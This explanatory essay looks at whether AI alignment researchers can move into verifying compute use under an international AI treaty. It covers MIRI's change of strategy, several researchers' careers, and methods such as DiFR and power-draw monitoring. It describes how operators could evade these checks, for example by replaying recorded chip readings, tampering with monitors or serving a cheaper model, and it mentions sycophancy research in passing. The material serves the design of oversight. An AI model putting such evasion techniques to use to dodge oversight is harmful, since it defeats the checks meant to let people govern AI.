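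MIRI's preference for AI safety experience may not be typical of organisations that work on treaties. Chaver says that policy research organisations such as RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy need people who combine a strong technical security background with policy skill and an understanding of catastrophic risk. MIRI's advertisement doesn't mention security.

Lucid Computing's customers want proof of where their data went and which model processed it, so the company has reason to hire people to build cryptographic products it can sell now. A treaty verifier facing a hostile government would need much more physical security, and possibly sensors that these customers would never buy. Amodo, another company, ranks drive, cultural fit and a record of excellent work above every skill it lists, which gives an unusual candidate some chance of being hired.

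Advertisements are also a poor guide to jobs that don't exist yet. No one can hire treaty inspectors before there is a treaty, and none of the five posts is for an inspector. Someone who chose a speciality by counting vacancies would overlook most measurement and inspection work, although an agreement could not begin without it.

### Whether the posts are hard to fill

80,000 Hours says the field is short of people "across the board" and tells experienced security professionals that they may find work faster than they expect. Chaver describes the lack of certain skills as the main obstacle to progress. Both have looked at the field more closely than most, but both want more people to enter it, and neither supports the claim with figures on applicants, unfilled posts or hiring times. In its older guide to hardware careers, 80,000 Hours said it was unclear whether the field needed many more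 experts or only a few.

The advertisements don't show whether suitable candidates are hard to find. MIRI has set no deadline for its researcher post, and Built In marks the notice as reposted. Amodo lets people apply to its verification team without choosing a role. Employers do these things when they can't find anyone suitable, but also when they are growing and welcome good candidates at any time.

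Pay is firmer evidence, at least for hardware security. In March 2026 NVIDIA advertised its *Senior Software Engineer, Attestation Services* (2026) post at $224,000 to $431,250, plus equity. Even the bottom of that range is above MIRI's, which is $120,000 to $200,000. A job board lists the Amodo post, in Sheffield or London, at €60,000, although salaries in Britain and California are hard to compare. AI developers want the same people too. OpenAI's *Hardware Platform Security Architect* would help design secure chips for a team that also works on trusted enclaves and confidential computing. An engineer who can make attestation work therefore has well-paid alternatives, so a small non-profit has to attract her partly by its purpose. Experts in evaluating AI systems may have such alternatives as well, so this evidence shows competition for hardware specialists but doesn't prove that they are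 scarcer than alignment researchers.

There can also be too few people working on a problem even when there are enough applicants for the available jobs. Chaver finds that policy research organisations can take on more staff, but that the technical organisations that should develop their proposals are "often missing" outside the AI companies. A security engineer convinced by her argument may find that nobody is hiring people to build the device he has in mind. This is presumably why Chaver and 80,000 Hours both ask for founders as well as engineers. An organisation with money for one post might therefore achieve more by hiring someone who can start and lead a project than by adding another specialist.

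Some people are trying to bring in professions that have paid little attention to AI so far. Chaver directs security professionals to Heron, which advises on information security careers, and 80,000 Hours mentions Heron's research fellowship. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* proposes commissioning experts to develop separate parts of a verification system, following the model of the US military research agency DARPA. It also proposes consulting specialists in nuclear non-proliferation about the inspection bodies an agreement would need. Yannick Mühlhäuser, a physicist by training who works on policy at the Future of Life Institute, is interested in how to involve communities "from hardware engineering to arms control", according to his profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

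These efforts are easier to document than their results. Hardware specialists have at least a laboratory and several employers offering salaries, while arms-control specialists have so far received mainly invitations. An inspector who accepted one would have to persuade an employer to create the job.

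## What researchers who moved from alignment brought and had to learn

A few alignment researchers have moved into verification. Most of those documented spent time at MIRI, which changed direction in 2023.

### MIRI's change of strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky came to doubt that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem. From 2013 it concentrated on "Agent Foundations", a largely mathematical programme about how an ideal agent should reason and choose. In 2017 it began more engineering-heavy research, but Nate Soares wrote in December 2020 that this work had "largely failed".

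From 2023, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research and made an international halt its main policy goal. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), it did so because its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and policymakers had responded better to warnings about extinction than those leaders had expected. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI hoped for a halt long enough "for the world to find some realistic path forward".

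Lisa Thiergart, then MIRI's research manager, recorded her disagreement in a footnote to the update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and she wanted more of it to support regulation, for example through safety standards. In February 2024, a month after the update, she founded MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The team does roughly what she asked for, though the footnote may not have been the reason. MIRI says the team treats verification mechanisms as technical research and pays less attention to law, economics and the design of institutions. Alignment research continued at MIRI, but a member of its communications staff, replying later in 2024 to a forum post by Roko, described it as "much less than before".

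When MIRI posted the update on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge of AI could do work that might need "quite different skill sets". MIRI seems to have dealt with this largely by recruiting other people. Of the four people MIRI profiles who have worked on the governance team, only Peter Barnett had first done technical alignment research at MIRI. Thiergart had managed such research there, while Aaron Scher and David Abecassis came from outside MIRI. MIRI's change of direction is therefore weaker evidence about retraining than it appears.

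### Scher, Barnett and Thiergart

Scher's time in alignment research was short. According to MIRI's profile *Aaron Scher*, he finished a psychology degree in 2022, spent a year learning about AI safety and helping the field grow, and began alignment research at MATS in the summer of 2023. He later managed four teams at SPAR, another training programme. The teams worked on interpretability and on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. He joined MIRI's governance team in July 2024.

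Scher's survey of verification methods, written with Thiergart, appeared that November. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it covers tracking chips, checking that they aren't doing large-scale training, and certifying model evaluations. Only the last of these is close to his earlier work. After about a year of alignment research, he apparently learned the field well enough in four months to survey it, unless he had started before he joined. Neither the survey nor his later work on a draft treaty required him to build anything.

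Barnett, by contrast, has a master's degree in physics and published research on quantum optics and quantum fluids before he worked on reward learning, which tries to infer what people want an AI system to do. He joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on technical alignment. On the governance team, he studies how regulators could use evaluations of AI systems and where those evaluations fail. This research falls under Goal 1B, which is to check whether declared work complies with the rule. Alignment expertise also seemed most useful for that goal when judged task by task.

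Thiergart's alignment research dealt directly with the inside of a model. At MATS in 2023 she worked with Alex Turner on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour while it runs. In a simple form, the researcher replaces the activations h at one layer with

h′ = h + cv

where v is a direction that corresponds to some trait and c sets the strength of the change. One way to find v is to run the model on two contrasting prompts and subtract one set of activations from the other. The researcher has to locate the right point in the model's software and intercept the numbers there, which Activation-DiFR also requires. Someone who had done this could have worked on that method almost at once.

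After MIRI, Thiergart became a senior director at the Institute for Security and Technology, where she helped run a task force on "security level 5", meaning protection of AI developers against the most capable state attackers. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) described the task force as a group of around 40 people from across the industry. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart* now lists her as founder and chief executive of a company called Security Level 5, and says the work has brought together more than 100 security engineering specialists. The company is building mock data centres to this standard. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* still lists her in the earlier post, but the MATS page is probably more recent, because it describes that post as past and mentions a 2026 fellowship.

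Her company aims to keep attackers out of AI data centres, which overlaps with verification but is not the same. Her career seems to have depended surprisingly little on activation steering. She also had a computer science degree and had studied machine learning for robotics, and her later work was largely bringing specialists together and setting goals for them. Her alignment background probably helped her understand why the problem mattered and talk to AI companies, but it seems unlikely to help with designing a tamper-evident lock.

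These are also cases in which the move worked. Employers and programmes wrote most of these profiles, and nobody publishes one about a researcher who tried verification and returned to alignment.

### The DiFR team

*DiFR*, the paper on checking a model's answers against a shared random seed, is the best example of people from an alignment programme producing a working verification tool. Four of its six authors list MATS as an affiliation: Adam Karvonen, Daniel Reuter, Luke Marks and Roy Rinberg, who also lists Harvard University. Adrià Garriga-Alonso was at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and Keri Warr was at the AI developer Anthropic. These affiliations don't establish what each author had studied before, since Anthropic, for instance, employs security engineers as well as alignment researchers.

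Karvonen and colleagues began with a commercial problem. They cite tests of companies that served the Kimi K2 model, some of which scored only 61 to 72 per cent on a rough measure of how closely the model's tool use matched a reference version. They also describe a fault in Anthropic's own service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A customer who wants to catch such faults needs much the same test as an inspector who suspects the operator of running a cheaper model, so two members of a MATS team could have joined the project for quite different reasons.

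The paper shows more clearly which skills the team had. They could run and alter models, handle activations, and design a cheat that defeated the simpler test. They also knew inference software well enough to release a version of their method for vLLM, a widely used library for serving models. Interpretability experience usually doesn't cover serving software, because a researcher can study a model for years with tools that never process several customers' requests at once. At least one of the six either knew it already or learned it during the project.

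Work at this boundary is still rough. *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, whose author thanks Reuter and Marks for conversations, warns that it is "fairly likely" to contain major errors. Its author published it anyway to suggest a way for others to model the problem.

### What an affiliation shows

The 2026 papers on power draw and chip readings also came from organisations connected with AI safety, but they seem to draw on other kinds of expertise.

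Gabriel Kulp has the clearest record. He worked on hardware governance and security before he measured power draw with Simone Gargiulo. He was the lead author of a January 2024 RAND paper on governing AI through hardware, and he helped write RAND's paper on verifying international agreements. The power-draw paper cites the 2024 paper, along with a 2026 paper on how some language models leak the text they are processing.

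Gargiulo is affiliated with Pivotal Research, which also supported the work. The experiment required someone who knew how to use measuring instruments, wherever they had learned it. The current probe was a coil that senses changes in a magnetic field, so it doesn't register steady current, and anyone who read its output as total power would misinterpret every recording. The two researchers also made a trial recording at 100 million readings a second before deciding that 10 million were enough.

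Robi Rahman of MIRI and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia developed the detector based on chip readings. Their experiments took about 117 hours of chip time, and for 49 kinds of work on a desktop computer they compared the chip's own power readings with those of a household smart plug. They needed skill in running models, designing disguises and fitting classifiers. An alignment researcher may have these skills, but so may a data scientist with no background in alignment.

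For their work on whole data centres, Kimpson and colleagues adapted a model of training power that Ko and Zhu had published in 2025 for studying the stability of electricity grids. Amodo supplied the chip and sensors for the later experiment in which Kimpson looked for hidden training on a single chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the network-tap design, explicitly sets aside the choice of rules and whether declared work complies with them, the two questions on which its designers might most have needed advice from alignment researchers.

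Counting the authors with a MATS, Pivotal or MIRI affiliation would mostly measure who funded the work, not how much of the field alignment researchers built. If AI safety funders supported nine out of ten verification papers, about nine out of ten would carry such a connection even if none of their authors had ever worked on alignment. Abecassis, for example, was a MATS scholar and then joined MIRI, so he appears to have followed the same path as Scher. But his MATS project was on competition between the United States and China, and before that he had been the lead designer of the strategy game Teamfight Tactics. Neither was alignment research, though his game design experience may have been useful for drafting a treaty that people will try to exploit.

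The affiliations show that organisations concerned with AI safety are willing to host this work, which matters to someone looking for a job. But showing that alignment expertise caused a result would require finding a step in the method that depended on it, or comparing similar projects by people with and without it. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison.

### Which skills carry over

The best-sourced estimate of learning time is for reading the literature. MIRI's *Recommendations for People Getting into Technical AI*, published in September 2026, suggests how to spend the "first couple dozen or so hours" after an introductory course in AI safety. MIRI adds that promising researchers have usually spent significant time on the field before starting a fellowship or internship. MIRI's own fellows had seven weeks for their projects, and in June 2026 MIRI published one of these projects,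 on whether trusted execution environments could support verification. Brewer and Barnett had asked for applicants with experience in research or policy, so seven weeks is how long a project took people who already knew how to do one.

These figures give little information about engineering skills. The times below are judgements, and they assume someone who works full time and has an experienced colleague to ask.

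| Skill | Empirical interpretability researcher | Security engineer new to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Running and training open models | Has it | 1 to 3 months |
| Reading and altering activations | Has it | About a month more |
| Designing tests that an opponent would try to pass | Has it for models, less for organisations | Has it |
| Inference software, including batching | 1 to 3 months | 3 to 6 months |
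| Chip arithmetic to the last digit | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Protocols that withstand a state | 2 years or more | Has it, if this was the person's speciality |
| Chip security and tamper evidence | Several years | Several years, unless already a hardware specialist |

The first three rows list what an alignment researcher can contribute immediately. She can set up a model on the first day, and she is used to checking whether a good score reflects the behaviour it was meant to measure. She can learn about inference software and chip arithmetic on a project, because she finds out quickly when she has made a mistake. If her rerun disagrees with the original in the last digit, she can trace the calculation back to the operation where the two first differ. No adversary is involved at that stage, and she can repeat the calculation as often as she needs and see the same behaviour from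 the chip.

Tamper evidence provides no such feedback. An engineer who designs a poor seal may believe for years that it works, until an inspector discovers that someone opened it long ago. Protocols have the same problem, since one may be unbroken only because no good attacker has tried. People learn these subjects largely by studying past failures and by having others break their designs, so a project should usually rely on a specialist for them.

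Cankaya, who wrote the exact emulator of NVIDIA's chips, seems to agree. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a complete system of network taps and recomputation that rival states could add to existing data centres. In a working draft of the paper, he calls his threat model "under-developed" and says it would benefit most from the advice of cybersecurity experts. He asks them, among other things, what makes a device secure against "rowhammer", an attack that reads one part of a memory chip so often that bits in a neighbouring part flip. He knew which attacks to worry about, but publicly asked for help in judging whether a particular device would withstand them.

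### Two researchers who might move

An interpretability researcher who wants to help make a halt possible might have spent four years running models of up to 30 billion parameters but never worked on a service with customers.

She could start with public material. Karvonen and colleagues used a method called Token-DiFR to check several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. They requested answers at temperature zero and compared them with those from a trusted copy of the model. Token-DiFR adds no random noise at that setting, so the company and the checker don't need to share a seed. She could repeat this check within weeks, then introduce a cheat and see whether the method catches it. She would have to learn how requests share a batch and why a different chip changes the result.

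Her knowledge of training would be more unusual in the search for disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp have published all 1,610 of their recordings. They say an important next step is to find disguises that are hard to detect but still let the operator adjust every weight in the model. Rahman and Tajdari have released the code for the work they recorded and invite others to defeat their classifier. For new measurements, she could approach Amodo, whose Side Channel Cloud offers chips with measuring equipment already attached. She would need someone with a background in signal analysis to tell her when an apparent result was caused by the probe.

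After a year she could plausibly be a good machine-learning systems engineer for verification, though this is a judgement and it assumes she likes the work. She would not have used most of what she knew about how a model represents ideas.

The conceptual theorist has a harder transition. He works on the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason, much as MIRI did in its Agent Foundations period, and has trained only one small model, so he can't begin with the experiments above. Learning to run large models reliably might take him three to six months, and he would then be competing with people who do it better.

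Thiergart's footnote suggests another role for him, because she thought MIRI could use its experience in Agent Foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for regulators. Such a person might also be suited to a problem in Cankaya's draft. When a hash fails to match, the two sides need an agreed procedure for finding out whether the cause was cheating, a faulty device or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray.

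Suppose that 1 per cent of sites cheat in a given month. The checks find a mismatch at 90 per cent of the cheating sites, and also at 5 per cent of the honest ones because of faults. The probability that a site with a mismatch is cheating is then

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

That is far too low for an accusation. A second check with the same error rates, on equipment whose faults are independent of the first, would raise it to about 77 per cent. But if poor equipment caused half of the honest sites to produce a mismatch every month, one mismatch would mean less than a 2 per cent chance of cheating. A state that planned to cheat would therefore have a reason to argue for cheap and unreliable monitors. The theorist is well prepared to notice this kind of incentive and work out which procedure removes it.

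A researcher who moved from alignment would still need engineers to tell him the real fault rates and whether the faults are independent. He could also move towards cryptographic protocols, where proofs matter more than experiments. A strong mathematician might become useful there in a year or two, but he would start again as a junior member of a field that already has many strong mathematicians. A game theorist or an arms-control lawyer might handle the procedure for investigating mismatches as well as he could.

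### A shared "security mindset"

People who expect alignment researchers to do well in verification often say that both fields require a "security mindset". The security expert Bruce Schneier described this in 2008 as the habit of looking at a system and seeing how someone could make it fail. His example was a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. A security engineer notices that the company will send ants to whatever address is written on the card.

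Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in 2017 in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. He describes ordinary paranoia as imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. Someone with a security mindset instead looks for a design whose safety rests on as few assumptions as possible, so that it also survives attacks nobody has imagined. Defenders of the comparison can also point out that both fields use red-teaming, in which a friendly group attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification.

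The critics mostly argue that security is a bad model for alignment. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that computer security is hard largely because an intelligent attacker searches for flaws, and ordinary training has no such attacker. Wei Dai had earlier questioned whether people could work on security instead of alignment, because he thought sufficiently general security would require understanding people's goals, which is the alignment problem.

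Both objections are much weaker for verification, because the operator is an intelligent attacker and the verifier has to secure particular devices and records rather than everything that anyone might value. The mindset therefore suits verification, even if one doubts that it suits alignment. Whether alignment researchers have that mindset, and how much it helps them, is a separate question.

Rahman and Tajdari repeatedly attacked their own classifier of chip readings but assumed that the operator couldn't alter the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp rejected that assumption because the operator could record readings during permitted work and replay them later. No improvement to the classifier would prevent this. Monfared and colleagues went further and trusted neither the chip nor its host computer.

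Rahman and Tajdari stated the assumption clearly and listed what the hardware would have to guarantee. In this case, people from both sides had the habit of asking how a scheme could fail, which is needed to find the weak assumption. They differed in whether they could replace it, which takes a probe or detailed knowledge of chip memory. This comparison covers only three papers, whose authors may have differed more in scope than in ability.

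Security engineers may also have to unlearn the habit of trying to stop every attack. In most of their work an attacker needs to succeed only once, but Cankaya points out that a covert adversary must stay hidden every time. If a cheating operator has to tamper with a monitor 50 times, and each attempt carries an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, its chance of never being discovered is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. An engineer who insisted on a perfect device might delay an agreement for years when several imperfect ones would have been enough. However, Cankaya also notes that the operator can practise on copies of the equipment first, so its chance of discovery per attempt may be much lower than a test would suggest.

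### Retraining researchers or hiring engineers

80,000 Hours argues that security professionals can learn about AI faster than AI specialists can learn security. The table above supports this for chips and protocols but not for inference software. On a two-year project to check a chatbot's answers, the interpretability researcher might be fully productive for about 22 months and the security engineer for about 19. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, so the manager should hire the better candidate. On a two-year project to design a tamper-evident enclosure, the researcher would still be learning when the funding ended.

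Alignment researchers are sometimes easier to hire than security engineers. Several programmes already introduce alignment researchers to verification, while an organisation on MIRI's pay scale can't match what NVIDIA offers someone who can get attestation working. But the supply of researchers isn't steady, since MIRI doesn't plan to run another fellowship soon.

Researchers who believe that unchecked AI development could kill everyone are also likely to stay with an unglamorous problem when a better-paid one comes along. But such strong conviction would be a significant drawback in an inspector, because the operator's government has to accept the inspectors' findings and might discount an alarm raised by someone who has publicly campaigned for a halt. An engineer with no opinion on superintelligence could be more persuasive. The drawback hardly matters for someone designing equipment in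 a laboratory.

The research a person gives up by moving is the hardest loss to estimate. MIRI's leaders consider it small because they think alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time without a halt. One person who replied to MIRI's update disputes this, guessing that only 10 to 20 people have ever developed their own line of attack on alignment and arguing that progress in such a field can come suddenly, as it did in physics with special relativity. If that guess is right, the departure of one original theorist removes 5 to 10 per cent of that effort. Chaver's count of people working on verification at data centres implied that one more full-time researcher would add around a tenth to the total. The theorist would therefore be leaving a tiny field they were good at for another tiny field.

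Empirical interpretability is different, because many more people work in it and a departing researcher is easier to replace. But an alignment researcher who accepts MIRI's argument for a halt also has to consider how the halt would end. In their draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues suggest a mature alignment field as one of the conditions for lifting the halt, and the field will take longer to mature if its best people leave.

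An organisation doesn't always have to choose between alignment researchers and security engineers, because specialists can help for a short time without changing careers. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a verification workshop that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held on 17 May 2026 alongside IEEE S&P, a major computer-security conference. Cankaya posted his design as a draft so that specialists could correct it in the comments. An alignment researcher could likewise spend two weeks trying to forge a training record for someone else's test, then return to her own work.
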